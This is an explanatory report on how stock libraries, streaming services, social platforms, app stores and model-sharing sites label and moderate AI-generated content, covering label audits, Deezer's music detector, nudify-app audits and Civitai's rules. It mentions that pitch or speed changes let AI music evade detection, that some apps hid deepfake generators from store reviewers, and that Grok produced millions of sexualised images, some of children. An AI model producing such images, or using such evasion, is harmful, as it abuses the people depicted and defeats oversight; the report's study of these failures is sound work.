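The 2% column probably better fits a library that bans AI uploads, since most contributors presumably obey the ban. A flag would then be more likely to be wrong at Getty Images and Shutterstock than at Adobe Stock, where almost half the collection carries an AI mark. Mistakes also do more harm at libraries with a ban, because a photographer loses every buyer there when the library wrongly refuses a picture, whereas a wrong label may put off only some of them.

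A service can require stronger evidence before it flags a file, which reduces false alarms but lets more AI files through. It can also make mistakes easier to correct. YouTube, which introduced its own detection system in May 2026, lets creators remove labels based on that system, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This seems a sensible division, but it is unusual, since *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms that let people appeal when the platform had mislabelled their own work.

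### From seller to reader: the 2023 war images

A correct label can still disappear before the image reaches the public. The best-known case involved AI images of the Israel-Hamas war that Adobe Stock was selling in the first weeks of the war in 2023.

Contributors had a modest financial reason to make AI images of the Israel-Hamas conflict. They earned 33% of the price, or between 33 cents and $26.40 per download, according to Thubron's *AI-generated images from Israel-Hamas conflict sold on Adobe Stock*. A search for "Israel-Palestine conflict" returned almost 1,000 results, and PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock is Selling AI-Generated Images of the Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023) reported that the overwhelming majority were AI images.

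The label worked at this stage, because Adobe required contributors to disclose AI use and marked the files "generated with AI". The most widely discussed picture, a photorealistic image of a missile attack on a city, even had "generative AI" in its title. Cam Wilson, who reported the story for the Australian news site Crikey, found that a handful of small news outlets, blogs and newsletters had still published it without marking it as AI-made, but he couldn't establish whether they knew it was.

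Readers saw the publisher's site, not Adobe's page, so they saw no AI label unless the publisher wrote a caption about AI. Neither the contributor nor Adobe had broken the disclosure rule.

Pixel Envy's *Adobe Stock Contains Generative Images of War and Horror* checked the articles visible in Wilson's screenshot and found that most had used the picture as an example of a generated image, to warn readers. Only a couple appeared to run it without acknowledgement. Some retellings exaggerated the episode, including Thubron's, which said that news publishers were passing the images off as real. The case shows that labels can get lost this way, but not how often this happens across the AI files that libraries license.

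Pixel Envy also reported that Adobe's "editorial" search filter, meant for news use, seemed to exclude generated images. Editors had to switch it on, and the article suggested letting buyers set filters like it by default. That would have helped careless editors, but not those who wanted a dramatic picture and didn't care about its source.

Adobe now keeps the words "generative AI" out of titles, so an editor who copies a title into a caption does not copy an AI warning with it.

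### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

Pictures from stock libraries, apps and image generators often end up on social networks, where auditors have done most of their testing. The auditors generate files with AI, upload them and record whether a label appears.

The Washington Post uploaded one AI video to eight platforms in 2025. According to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the video's Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to read and that did not mention AI.

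In a larger audit that October, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. If so, some labels are missing because platforms chose not to show them, and better metadata would not change that.

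Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a different test on 21 September 2026 with 17 files from ten tools and found labels on 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
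| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram appears to have improved a lot, but the two tests used different tools and the second was very small. Indicator also found that the result could depend on the device used for the upload. The figures suggest that coverage is patchy and probably improving, but they are weaker evidence for any ranking.

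The reliability of labels depends heavily on whether the generator and the platform use the same kind of mark. In March, Meta's generator recorded AI use in an ordinary metadata field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, and did not seem to add Content Credentials. The IPTC reported that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Even a shared standard doesn't guarantee a label. In September, OpenAI's files carried ordinary metadata, Content Credentials and a watermark, but neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled them.

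Test uploads are easy cases because the tester leaves the marks intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues instead studied posts that people actually encounter, collecting 10,722 from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examining 500 by hand. Among 400 posts found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning fabrications that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

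That 33% is uncertain because the sample is small and the reviewers counted a post as fake only when they saw clear signs. They admit they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs of fakery carried an AI label.

### A service that checks every upload itself

Since January 2025, Deezer, a French music-streaming company, has checked incoming tracks with its own detection software rather than relying on marks supplied by uploaders or generators. The software looks for inaudible traces that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer tags albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks and keeps those tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that about 90,000 AI tracks arrive each day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days in June. These tracks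 account for only 1% to 3% of listening, and Deezer classed up to 85% of that listening in 2025 as fraudulent, meaning someone had faked the plays to collect royalties.

The company that detects an AI track also controls the page where the listener sees the tag, so nobody in between has to pass the information on. This removes several of the points at which a picture's label gets lost.

The system's reliability depends on the detector, though. Deezer states that its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, fewer than 1% of flags would be wrong even if only 2% of uploads were AI-made. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested a detection method that Deezer's researchers had published and found higher error rates. The method was right 97.6% of the time on average across AI and human music, but it wrongly flagged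 5.6% of 8,672 older human recordings of a kind it had not been trained on.

On a peak day, Deezer receives somewhat fewer than 90,000 human-made tracks. It would wrongly flag fewer than nine of them at its stated rate, and about 5,000 at the rate Liu and colleagues measured. The deployed system may well be better than the published method, which Liu and colleagues trained on their own data. Deezer's announcement does not describe the test behind its figure, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two rates. Deezer also tags by album instead of by track, which it says reduces errors.

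Evasion is a more serious weakness. When Liu and colleagues changed the pitch or speed of AI tracks, the Deezer method missed 93.6% of them. Deezer's own researchers, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, had warned of the problem in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025). They found that an earlier detector was 99.8% accurate, but that it missed almost all of the AI audio from some sources when they shifted the pitch by up to two semitones. Further training on altered audio restored the accuracy. They concluded that a detector needs constant patching, like antivirus software.

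Other services can't assume that a detector they buy will be as accurate as Deezer's. Liu and colleagues tested two commercial detectors. One missed 29% of AI tracks, and the other flagged 71% of human tracks as AI.

Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that hides fully AI-generated music from search results (Deezer, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). A song that a person wrote and an AI model reworked could therefore remain visible. The Deezer method that Liu and colleagues tested also missed 37% of such mixed tracks.

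### What labels do to the people who see them

In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer (2026), 80% agreed that services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Many listeners seem not to know what they are hearing. Although 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of 57% of the 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October. The two figures describe different groups, but that doesn't easily explain such a wide gap.

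Experiments are less reassuring than surveys. Rijsbosch and colleagues review a group of experiments and report that labels can help people recognise AI content and resist misinformation, but several of the studies also found harmful side effects. People became less willing to believe true claims in posts illustrated with labelled AI images. Labelled fakes still had some influence, an effect that Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied using deepfake videos with explicit warnings. Other work found confusion about what an AI label means, which is understandable when the same label may cover both a retouched background and a fabricated war scene.

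Labels can also reduce engagement with a post, so a creator who expects fewer likes or comments has a reason not to tick the box disclosing AI use. Honest creators can then lose engagement that dishonest ones keep. The effects that Rijsbosch and colleagues list concern belief and engagement, not sales. That gap matters for stock libraries, since a picture buyer who sees the label may simply be glad of a cheap image.

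The most important side effect of partial labelling is that it can make misleading AI content without a label more believable. Viewers who get used to seeing labels start to assume that unlabelled pictures are genuine. *Unspectacular Feed* warns against this inference. If 30% of the posts in a feed of one million are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those, 200,000 of the 900,000 unlabelled posts are still AI-made. A missing label therefore lowers the chance that a post is AI-made only from 30% to 22%.

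If the platform labelled 90% of the AI posts, only about 4% of the unlabelled posts would be AI-made, so viewers would have good reason to trust a post without a label. That trust would extend to the remaining fakes, many of which would come from people who had removed the marks on purpose.

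## How do app stores police apps built on other companies' models?

Apple's App Store and Google Play, the main stores for iPhones and Android phones, review apps before offering them to the public, so they have to judge an AI app before it has generated any content. Many AI photo apps contain no image model. They send the user's photo and instructions to a model on a remote server, often another company's, and display the result. A store can inspect the app and test its features, but it can't inspect the model.

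### What the stores check before an app goes on sale

The maker of the photo app that produced the fake picture of the mayor submits the app with a description, answers that determine its age rating, and a test account for the reviewers. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) describes what Google Play expects from apps with generative features. Reviewers must be able to reach every AI feature, including those limited to subscribers or certain countries. App makers should also keep records of their own safety tests, such as evidence that the model refuses to undress people in photographs. Google warns that reviews of these apps may take longer.

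Apple and Google both hold the app maker responsible for what the model does. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) state that developers are responsible for everything in their apps, including other companies' software components. Google tells developers to add their own checks on what users submit and what the model returns, and not to rely only on the model's built-in filters.

Apple also requires apps to disclose where they send personal data, including to another company's AI, and to get explicit permission first, according to 9to5Mac. A nudify app that sends a recognisable person's photograph to an unnamed company seems to break this rule, regardless of the image it gets back. Ding and colleagues found that such apps do not disclose which model they run, so the privacy rule might be easier to enforce than a ban that requires reviewers to catch the app producing a nude.

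Age ratings depend even more on the developer. Both stores base them on developers' descriptions of their own apps, according to *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) by the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of Campaign for Accountability, an American nonprofit that campaigns against corporate misconduct. A false description therefore also gets an app past parental controls, which use the rating to decide what a child may download.

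The stores also check advertising, which can be explicit even when an app's store page is bland. Google enforces its rules against any app that advertises a nudify function on any platform, even if the app has no such function. When it suspends an app over non-consensual intimate imagery, it also bars the app from advertising and earning money through Google's services.

### What the rules say about AI-made intimate images

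Google Play bans apps that help people create or distribute non-consensual sexual content. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a January press release, quotes a more specific Google ban on apps "that claim to undress people or see through clothing". It also quotes Apple's rules at the time, which prohibited "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and content that was "just plain creepy". Apple's wording clearly covered nudify apps but left more to the reviewer's judgement than Google's did.

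Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, compared the company's announcement with the guidelines themselves and found that they did not quite match. The announcement tells apps to "proactively prevent and remove" non-consensual intimate imagery, including images made with AI. The guideline on user-generated content, numbered 1.2, lists such imagery among the problems that these apps present, and then requires four safeguards:

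- a way to filter objectionable material before it appears
- a way to report offensive content, with timely responses
- the ability to block abusive users
- published contact details

The safeguards are much the same as before, but the guideline now names "AI content creation apps", which makes it harder for the maker of a general image generator to argue that the rule applies only to social networks.

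A second change, guideline 2.5.19, concerns functions hidden inside ordinary apps. Apple's announcement uses the term bait-and-switch for apps that "misrepresent their purpose during review and only reveal harmful capabilities" after approval, and gives nudification as its example. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026) ("Apple's new App Store rules take effect, with the strictest review yet of AI deepfakes") reports that the penalties include removal of the app and expulsion from the developer programme.

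Apple wrote that its store had long prohibited both pornographic apps and hidden features, and its 2025 guidelines already threatened to expel developers who tried to trick reviewers. The procedure for lesser violations also predates October. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), published in June, quotes a rule under which Apple may remove an app until its developer shows improvement, depending on how the developer responds. "Egregious or repeated behavior" justifies immediate removal. Rijo reports that Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in the previous year for violations of all kinds.

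Apple announced the changes three days after TTP asked it to comment on a forthcoming report about nudify apps, which suggests that outside pressure played a part. Apple may have started work on the guidelines much earlier, but the date seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Why review sees only a sample

A reviewer can read an app's full description but can test only a few of the requests that users might make. Suppose an honest developer builds a photo app on a model whose filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse. A reviewer who makes 50 such attempts has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no failures, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 100,000 users each make one such attempt, about 1,000 will succeed.

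These numbers are only an illustration, but they explain how an app can pass a careful review and still produce a lot of abusive images. They also assume that the app stays the same after approval, which it need not do. Apple and Google can examine an update that the developer sends through the store, but several kinds of change never pass through it:

- The model's developer may replace the model or loosen its filters, perhaps without the app maker noticing.
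- The app maker may switch to a different model, or change the hidden instructions that its server adds to each request.
- If the app displays pages from a website, its maker can put new pages there.
- The app maker's server may show one version of the app to some users and a different version to others.

9to5Mac reports that Apple requires apps that load software from elsewhere to let users identify content that exceeds the app's age rating, and to keep underage users away from it. Like the age ratings, these rules depend on the developer's honesty unless someone at Apple checks the app again.

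Aquino writes that safety is more than "a one-time check" and that Google repeatedly tests apps for controls against non-consensual intimate imagery throughout their time on the store. Google also takes reports from specialist organisations through its Priority Flagger Program. Repeated testing should catch a model that has become more permissive since approval. It works less well against a server that recognises testers, because they then have no chance of seeing a failure, however many attempts they make.

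### Three audits of the stores

TTP searched both stores three times in 2026, using a different method each time. In January it looked for apps that could turn photographs of women into sexualised images, and found 55 on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI “nudify” apps operating across the App Store* reports that 38 were in both, so the audit found 64 different apps.

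The April audit examined how people find these apps. TTP searched each store for a set of explicit terms, then downloaded and tested the top ten apps for each term. The searches returned 46 different apps on Apple's store and 49 on Google's. Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026) states that roughly 40% of them could show women nude or scantily clad. Android Authority (2026) gives the counts as 18 on Apple's store and 20 on Google's.

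That 40% describes what someone finds when searching for such apps, not how common they are among AI photo apps in general. It is still a bad result, because the explicit search terms were the easiest for a store to block and the apps they returned were the easiest to check.

The stores also steered searchers toward nudify apps through autocomplete and ads. When TTP typed part of an explicit term, Apple's autocomplete suggested a longer one, and several of the top ten results for that suggestion were nudify apps. Google's suggestions led to fewer such apps. 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows* reports that an ad for a nudify app was the top result in three of the Apple searches. Apple sells and places all the ads in its store, so no other company approved them. Google showed a row of ads for some of the most explicit apps in the audit.

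In October, TTP tested which apps a child could reach. On each store, it created two accounts for a fictional 13-year-old American boy, one with parental controls. The controls limited him to apps rated suitable for his age and required a parent to approve every download. Researchers then searched for 14 terms, more than half of them ordinary phrases about editing photos or making videos, and tested the first 15 apps for each term with AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist.

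The four accounts had access to 135 apps that TTP classed as nudify apps. For the accounts with parental controls, the figures were 24 apps on Apple's store and 51 on Google's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Researchers' 13-Year-Old Test Accounts Downloaded 135 'Nudify' Apps From Apple and Google* (2026). A parent still had to approve each download, but would have relied on a rating based on the developer's own answers.

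| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What TTP searched for | Apps that could sexualise photographs of women | Explicit terms, top ten apps for each | 14 terms, many of them ordinary, first 15 apps for each |
| Nudify apps on Google Play | 55 | 20 | 135 across both stores |
| Nudify apps on Apple's store | 47 | 18 | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
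| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

The increase in October doesn't show that the stores got worse, because TTP had searched for more terms, tested more apps for each one and included many more ordinary phrases. Both stores had also blocked searches for the most explicit terms by October, which suggests some improvement, since those terms still returned results in April. But the apps were still easy to find with ordinary search terms.

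TTP's October tally covered more than apps that make fake nudes. According to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), it also included apps that could put a person in a bikini or lingerie. Doing this to a classmate's photograph is clearly abusive, and a store shouldn't offer such an app to a 13-year-old.

### What the downloads and the $3.9 billion measure

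The download totals include every download of an app that can make sexualised images, whatever each person used it for, so they don't measure abuse, though campaigners and journalists often quote them as if they did. Someone who installs a video generator to animate a picture of their dog is included, and is counted again if they install the same app on a new phone. The totals also include downloads from before an app gained the abusive function.

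The audits' figures depend heavily on which apps were included. The 64 apps found in January averaged about 11 million downloads and $1.8 million in revenue each, while the 135 found in October averaged about 41 million downloads and $29 million. Small apps built for undressing people are unlikely to have grown that much in nine months. More likely, TTP's ordinary search terms brought in very popular general-purpose apps whose filters failed its tests.

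Face-swap apps show why the line is hard to draw. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes apps that look harmless in the store while their makers advertise them elsewhere for making non-consensual images. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used to make deepfake nudes* found that the unsafe ones had almost 60 million downloads on Google Play. It also estimated that the ten highest-earning ones still on Apple's store together made just over $186,000 in a month. At that rate they would earn about $2.2 million a year, a tiny fraction of TTP's $3.9 billion total. The comparison is rough because it covers only ten face-swap apps still on sale at one store, but it suggests that most of the money in TTP's total came from elsewhere.

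TTP's $3.9 billion is the apps' global revenue as estimated by AppMagic, a mobile analytics firm. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, mistakenly writes that Apple and Google had made a combined $3.9 billion. The stores take a commission of up to 30% on in-app purchases, according to Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies*.

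TTP does not specify whether the $3.9 billion is before or after that commission. If customers paid $3.9 billion, the stores took at most about $1.2 billion. If developers kept that amount, customers paid up to $5.6 billion and the stores took up to $1.7 billion. Much of the money presumably came from people who never made an abusive image.

Sherman also names Grok, xAI's chatbot, as an example of the apps behind the figure. TTP's headline findings give one total for all 135 apps, so they don't show how much of the money came from Grok.

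The harm is still considerable. The senators' letters to the stores in November cited a 2024 survey in which 15% of American public high school students knew of AI-made intimate imagery depicting someone at their school. The survey is a much better measure of harm than download counts, although it doesn't show which apps, if any, the students had used.

### Apps that show reviewers a different face

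In November 2026, the magazine WIRED and researchers from the nonprofit AI Forensics described a network of apps designed to get past review (Patel, 2026, *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*). Operators marketed the apps as pet portrait makers, language tutors and fitness coaches. After installation, each app sent a server details such as the user's language and what had referred them to the app. The server's response determined whether the app displayed the advertised features or a generator of explicit images.

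The researchers did not work out every condition the server used, but they found a possible link between the hidden features and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers who opened the app from inside the store would therefore have seen only a pet portrait maker.

WIRED's headline number counted connected apps and web domains together, though several retellings reported it as 400 apps. In September the researchers found 27 of the network's apps on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total, and Apple later removed 19 from its own store. These apps had far fewer downloads than the ones in TTP's audits, but their downloads are better evidence of abusive intent, because some users had come from ads for deepfake content. Other users may have had harmless purposes, such as making a picture of their cat as a human.

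Apple blamed the developers. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them". Developers had then changed the website the apps drew their content from and advertised the new version on another company's platform.

This is a fair defence of the first review but a weaker one of what happened afterwards, since Apple had already written a rule against the tactic two weeks before WIRED published. Three Democratic senators made the same complaint in *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026), asking whether Apple and Google could spot repeat offenders, break up coordinated networks and "monitor apps after approval".

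Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and did not respond to the magazine. The repeated testing that Google described in August may have caught the apps after some delay, or someone else may have reported them, so the case doesn't show how well the testing works.

To catch this kind of app, a store probably has to act like a customer. Its testers could follow the ads, install the app from there and use an ordinary phone that can't be traced to the store. But the information they need is spread across companies. Meta had the ads and knew which apps they led to, while the stores had the developer accounts. Meta told WIRED that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising, but similar ads and apps were still appearing when the investigation ended.

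Google's rule that an app can be removed from its store because of its ads is the most useful one here. The operator has to advertise the hidden function to someone, so Google can enforce the rule without anyone having to trigger the function. However, a rival could in principle run explicit ads for an innocent app, so Google would have to establish who had paid for them. Paul Bouchaud, a lead researcher at AI Forensics, said the network's ads ran under fake payer names, which makes that harder.

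### What happens after a report

Apps mostly came down after somebody outside the stores had pointed them out, at least as far as the public record shows.

In January, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps that TTP had identified. *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (Sellers, 2026) reports that TTP could find only 24 removals. Of the 47 apps, 19 would remain on sale even by Apple's count. Google suspended several apps but declined to tell journalists how many, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps* (2026). TTP may have counted some apps that the stores judged to be within the rules, but neither company published a list that would let anyone check.

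After the April audit, Google told 404 Media that it was still investigating and told TTP that it had suspended many of the apps. Apple also responded, but AppleInsider found that one app it had written about was still available and advertised in the store. Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026) reports that Apple removed several apps in July, after San Francisco officials had sent letters. The letters named eight apps on Apple's store and five on Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify apps* (2026). In October, Google suspended apps again and restricted more search terms.

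Removing an app from a store also doesn't necessarily stop people who already have it from using it. TTP found that apps Apple and Google had taken down still worked on the test phones, because the installed copies could still contact their servers and get responses from the models behind them. To stop existing users, a store would have to disable the app on their phones or, if it could identify the model's supplier, persuade that company to cut off the app maker.

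Campaign for Accountability suggests that the stores may enforce their rules poorly because they earn commission and advertising money from these apps. That is possible, but the apps built mainly for abuse seem to earn very little by Apple's or Google's standards, and bad publicity does both companies some harm. Indifference, or the expense of checking apps repeatedly, would explain the poor enforcement just as well.

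### Grok and the large developer

Grok is a different case from the disposable apps because it is a general-purpose chatbot and xAI both trains the model and makes the app. Grok generated the sexualised images that spread on the social network X from late December 2025. Engadget puts the total at around three million in 11 days, including about 22,000 that involved children.

Both stores were still offering Grok when TTP published its January audit. Apple removed at least 24 small apps that month but kept Grok. Sellers reports that Apple threatened to remove Grok but did not do so. According to IT之家, Apple warned xAI that it would remove the app if the company continued to allow such images, and approved an updated version only after xAI added safeguards. On 3 December 2026, Sherman wrote that both stores still carried the app.

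Sherman sees the stores' inaction as a failure that state attorneys general should now correct. The scale of the harm strongly supports this view, since it would surely count as "egregious" under the rule Apple published in June. That rule does not exempt well-known companies, and the app's other uses did not lessen the harm to the people in the pictures.

Apple had some reason to warn xAI instead of removing Grok, though. Removal would not have stopped anyone from using Grok through a web browser or X, and it would have taken the app away from people who used it for ordinary purposes. A warning could also achieve more with xAI than with most app makers, because xAI could change both the model and the filters around it. The maker of a small photo app that runs on another company's model can add filters but can't change the model. Short of removal, Apple could also hold back updates until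 it was satisfied with the safeguards. IT之家's account does not describe those safeguards or how Apple tested them, so it is unclear how much the warning achieved.

The threat probably mattered more to xAI than it would have to the operators that WIRED exposed. An operator with hundreds of apps and domains loses little when Apple deletes one, and can try again under another name. A company with a famous product can't do that, so removal would hurt it badly. But Apple is also less willing to remove a famous app, because users would complain and the owner would quite possibly fight the decision in public.

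Apple gave xAI a warning and time to fix the problem, which is roughly the procedure that Apple's guidelines set out by June. This one episode can't establish that Apple favours large developers as a matter of policy. A smaller developer whose filter lets prohibited content through could reasonably ask for the same treatment. Apple could make such requests easier to judge by publishing how many warnings it issues, to whom, and how many end in removal.

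## How do model-sharing sites judge what users upload?

A model host receives a file of model weights and whatever description the uploader chose to write, and it can publish both without running the model. Most of its evidence about how people will use the model therefore comes from the uploader. An app reviewer, by contrast, can open the app and try it.

### The evidence that comes with a file

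Suppose the hobbyist uploads the LoRA of the mayor to Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users in November 2024. The easiest evidence for Civitai to check is the model's name, tags and description, all of which the hobbyist writes. In late 2023, Civitai's moderators reviewed new images made with a model if the uploader had marked the model as representing a real person or a minor. Gorwa and Veale thought it unlikely that anyone making abusive material would volunteer for this check. Some uploaders also used coded terms to hide what a model reproduced.

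Sample images show some of what a model can do, but the uploader picks them. Six pictures of a mayor in a suit don't show what else the model can produce.

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a report for the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, describes how Civitai checks uploaded models. Automated tools look for signs of minors in a model's metadata, tags, filenames and images, and human moderators work alongside them. Civitai put the accuracy of the image detectors it had built itself at 75% to 80%. Thorn publishes what companies tell it without auditing the answers.

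Training data would often be more revealing, but hosts seldom receive it. If a LoRA was trained on a folder of photographs of one woman, for example, there is little doubt that it reproduces her. Portnoff (2024) reports in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that Civitai was considering asking uploaders to warrant that they had cleaned their data. Civitai worried that publishing the answers would point abusers to the models without safeguards. Thorn suggested that Civitai could use the answers to decide which models to accept.

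A host could run a model to get evidence that the uploader hadn't written or selected. In late 2024, Civitai did not test new models before publishing them. Its staff had outlined a way to load each new file onto isolated hardware, give it a fixed set of prompts and scan the results with software. But they lacked the machines to do this for each day's uploads, and no automated testing tool was ready. Civitai later told Thorn that some models cause problems only when given certain prompts, so a fixed set would miss some of these.

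Hosts can also learn about a model from complaints after it is published. Civitai's form for reporting a model requires evidence that the model made the offending picture. This protects uploaders from false accusations, but a woman who finds a fake of herself usually has the picture and doesn't know which model made it. When moderators confirm a complaint, Civitai can remove the model and add its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, to a list that blocks anyone from uploading that file again, though not other models with the same ability.

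In autumn 2024, Civitai estimated that it was removing five to ten models a month because they could produce child sexual abuse imagery. It had also blocked more than 400 attempts to upload such models since April. Civitai found these models mainly through user reports, so the figures are a poor guide to how many it was hosting.

The remaining evidence is the licence, which can identify the model the file derives from and the uses that the model's developer forbids, but it is useful only if someone enforces it.

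### Early disputes and the tools they produced

Up to late 2023, Gorwa and Veale followed Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub, a much older site for sharing software that also holds models. These hosts relied on four tools: restricting access, enforcing licences, moderating automatically and making policy in public. They mostly worked out how to use these tools during arguments about particular files.

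Hugging Face had no content policy when it began hosting models. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, let it remove anything that concerned it. In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher and YouTuber, uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from an internet board known for far-right hate. He had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the board. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model available with stronger disclaimers but no interactive demo. Staff eventually blocked all access because they could find no licence or gate that would limit the model to researchers. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and people could have used this one to study or detect hate speech.

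In 2018, GitHub appears to have limited a popular face-swapping program to people with an account, a restriction it seems to have lifted in 2019. That year somebody posted a program that undressed women in photographs, and GitHub quickly removed copies of it under its rule against obscene content. Both programs could produce abusive images, but the face-swapper could also be used for comedy and satire, while the undressing program had no other purpose. Gorwa and Veale nevertheless found copies of the undressing program on GitHub in autumn 2023.

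Hugging Face lets uploaders require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. Because the site did not verify those details, Gorwa and Veale suspected that the step could amount to "friction theatre". For Meta's Llama 2 models, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list that Meta supplied, a stricter check that few hobbyist uploaders could run.

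**Licences.** Some licences let people use a model for any purpose except those listed. OpenRAIL, a popular family of these licences, forbids realistic fakes of people unless they are declared to be fake. Its share of the models on Hugging Face rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. Uploaders can attach almost any licence, and Hugging Face's policy allows it to restrict content that breaks an "applicable license".

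Under this policy, Hugging Face removed a model in August 2023 that apparently let people make recordings of Xi Jinping, China's leader, singing. Staff cited the underlying voice-conversion software's licence, which banned political and religious uses. Hugging Face published the takedown request with parts blacked out, so it is unclear who complained. It removed a second model, named after Winnie the Pooh, without publishing any request. GitHub received a similar demand in 2021, based on Chinese law rather than a licence, and apparently declined to remove the files worldwide.

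The case shows that licences are a weak standard for moderation. A host judging a copyright complaint can often check whether the uploader had permission to share the file, but for a complaint about a use restriction it has to determine what people are doing with the file, or whether its output is "realistic" or "political". Gorwa and Veale argue that if the people who issue these licences don't enforce them, hosts will have to, which makes content moderation more expensive and less consistent. The licences also do nothing to control the upload of the original model.

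Licences constrain a host more when it runs the model itself. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its own image generator the day before, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

**Public policy-making.** Hugging Face's staff argued about GPT-4chan on the model's own page, where Kilcher could reply. GitHub was similarly open after two disputes of its own. In one of them, in 2020, it removed a program for downloading YouTube videos after the American record industry asked it to. Following a public outcry and legal advice, it restored the program and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against such demands.

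In 2021 GitHub deleted code that showed how to attack Microsoft's Exchange email software. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists, and some suspected GitHub of acting for Microsoft, its owner. GitHub then proposed a rule against malware that supported ongoing attacks. After consultation it adopted a narrower rule, aimed at attackers who used GitHub's own servers to deliver the malware.

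Gorwa and Veale doubt that a host can debate every decision in public as it grows. Hugging Face did not publicly debate its decision on the Xi Jinping model, and it deleted the discussion page along with the model.

Civitai's staff said they copied the site's first terms of service from a standard hosting contract because "none of us are lawyers". When an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, the company responded by holding a contest for the best imitation. In mid-2023 it introduced fuller rules, under which Amazon's image-recognition software scanned every uploaded image. Users complained that the software deleted harmless work and missed serious violations, some involving depictions of children.

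### How Civitai came to ban real people

Civitai tightened its rules on real people in several steps over two years.

| Date | Rule on real people |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Users may share models of real people, but not sexual or suggestive pictures of them |
| November 2023 | The picture rules also cover images that users generate on the site |
| August 2024 | Users may no longer post paid requests for depictions of real people |
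| Spring 2025 | Content showing real people earns nothing and is harder to find |
| 22 May 2025 | No models or images of real people |

Civitai's 2023 rules applied to pictures, not models, and required pictures of real people to show them in what the policy called "conservative high school dress code". The rules did little to stop abuse. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) describes how users of forums for non-consensual imagery downloaded models from Civitai and made the images on their own or rented computers. Most of the models depicted film stars and minor internet celebrities, but some depicted private people.

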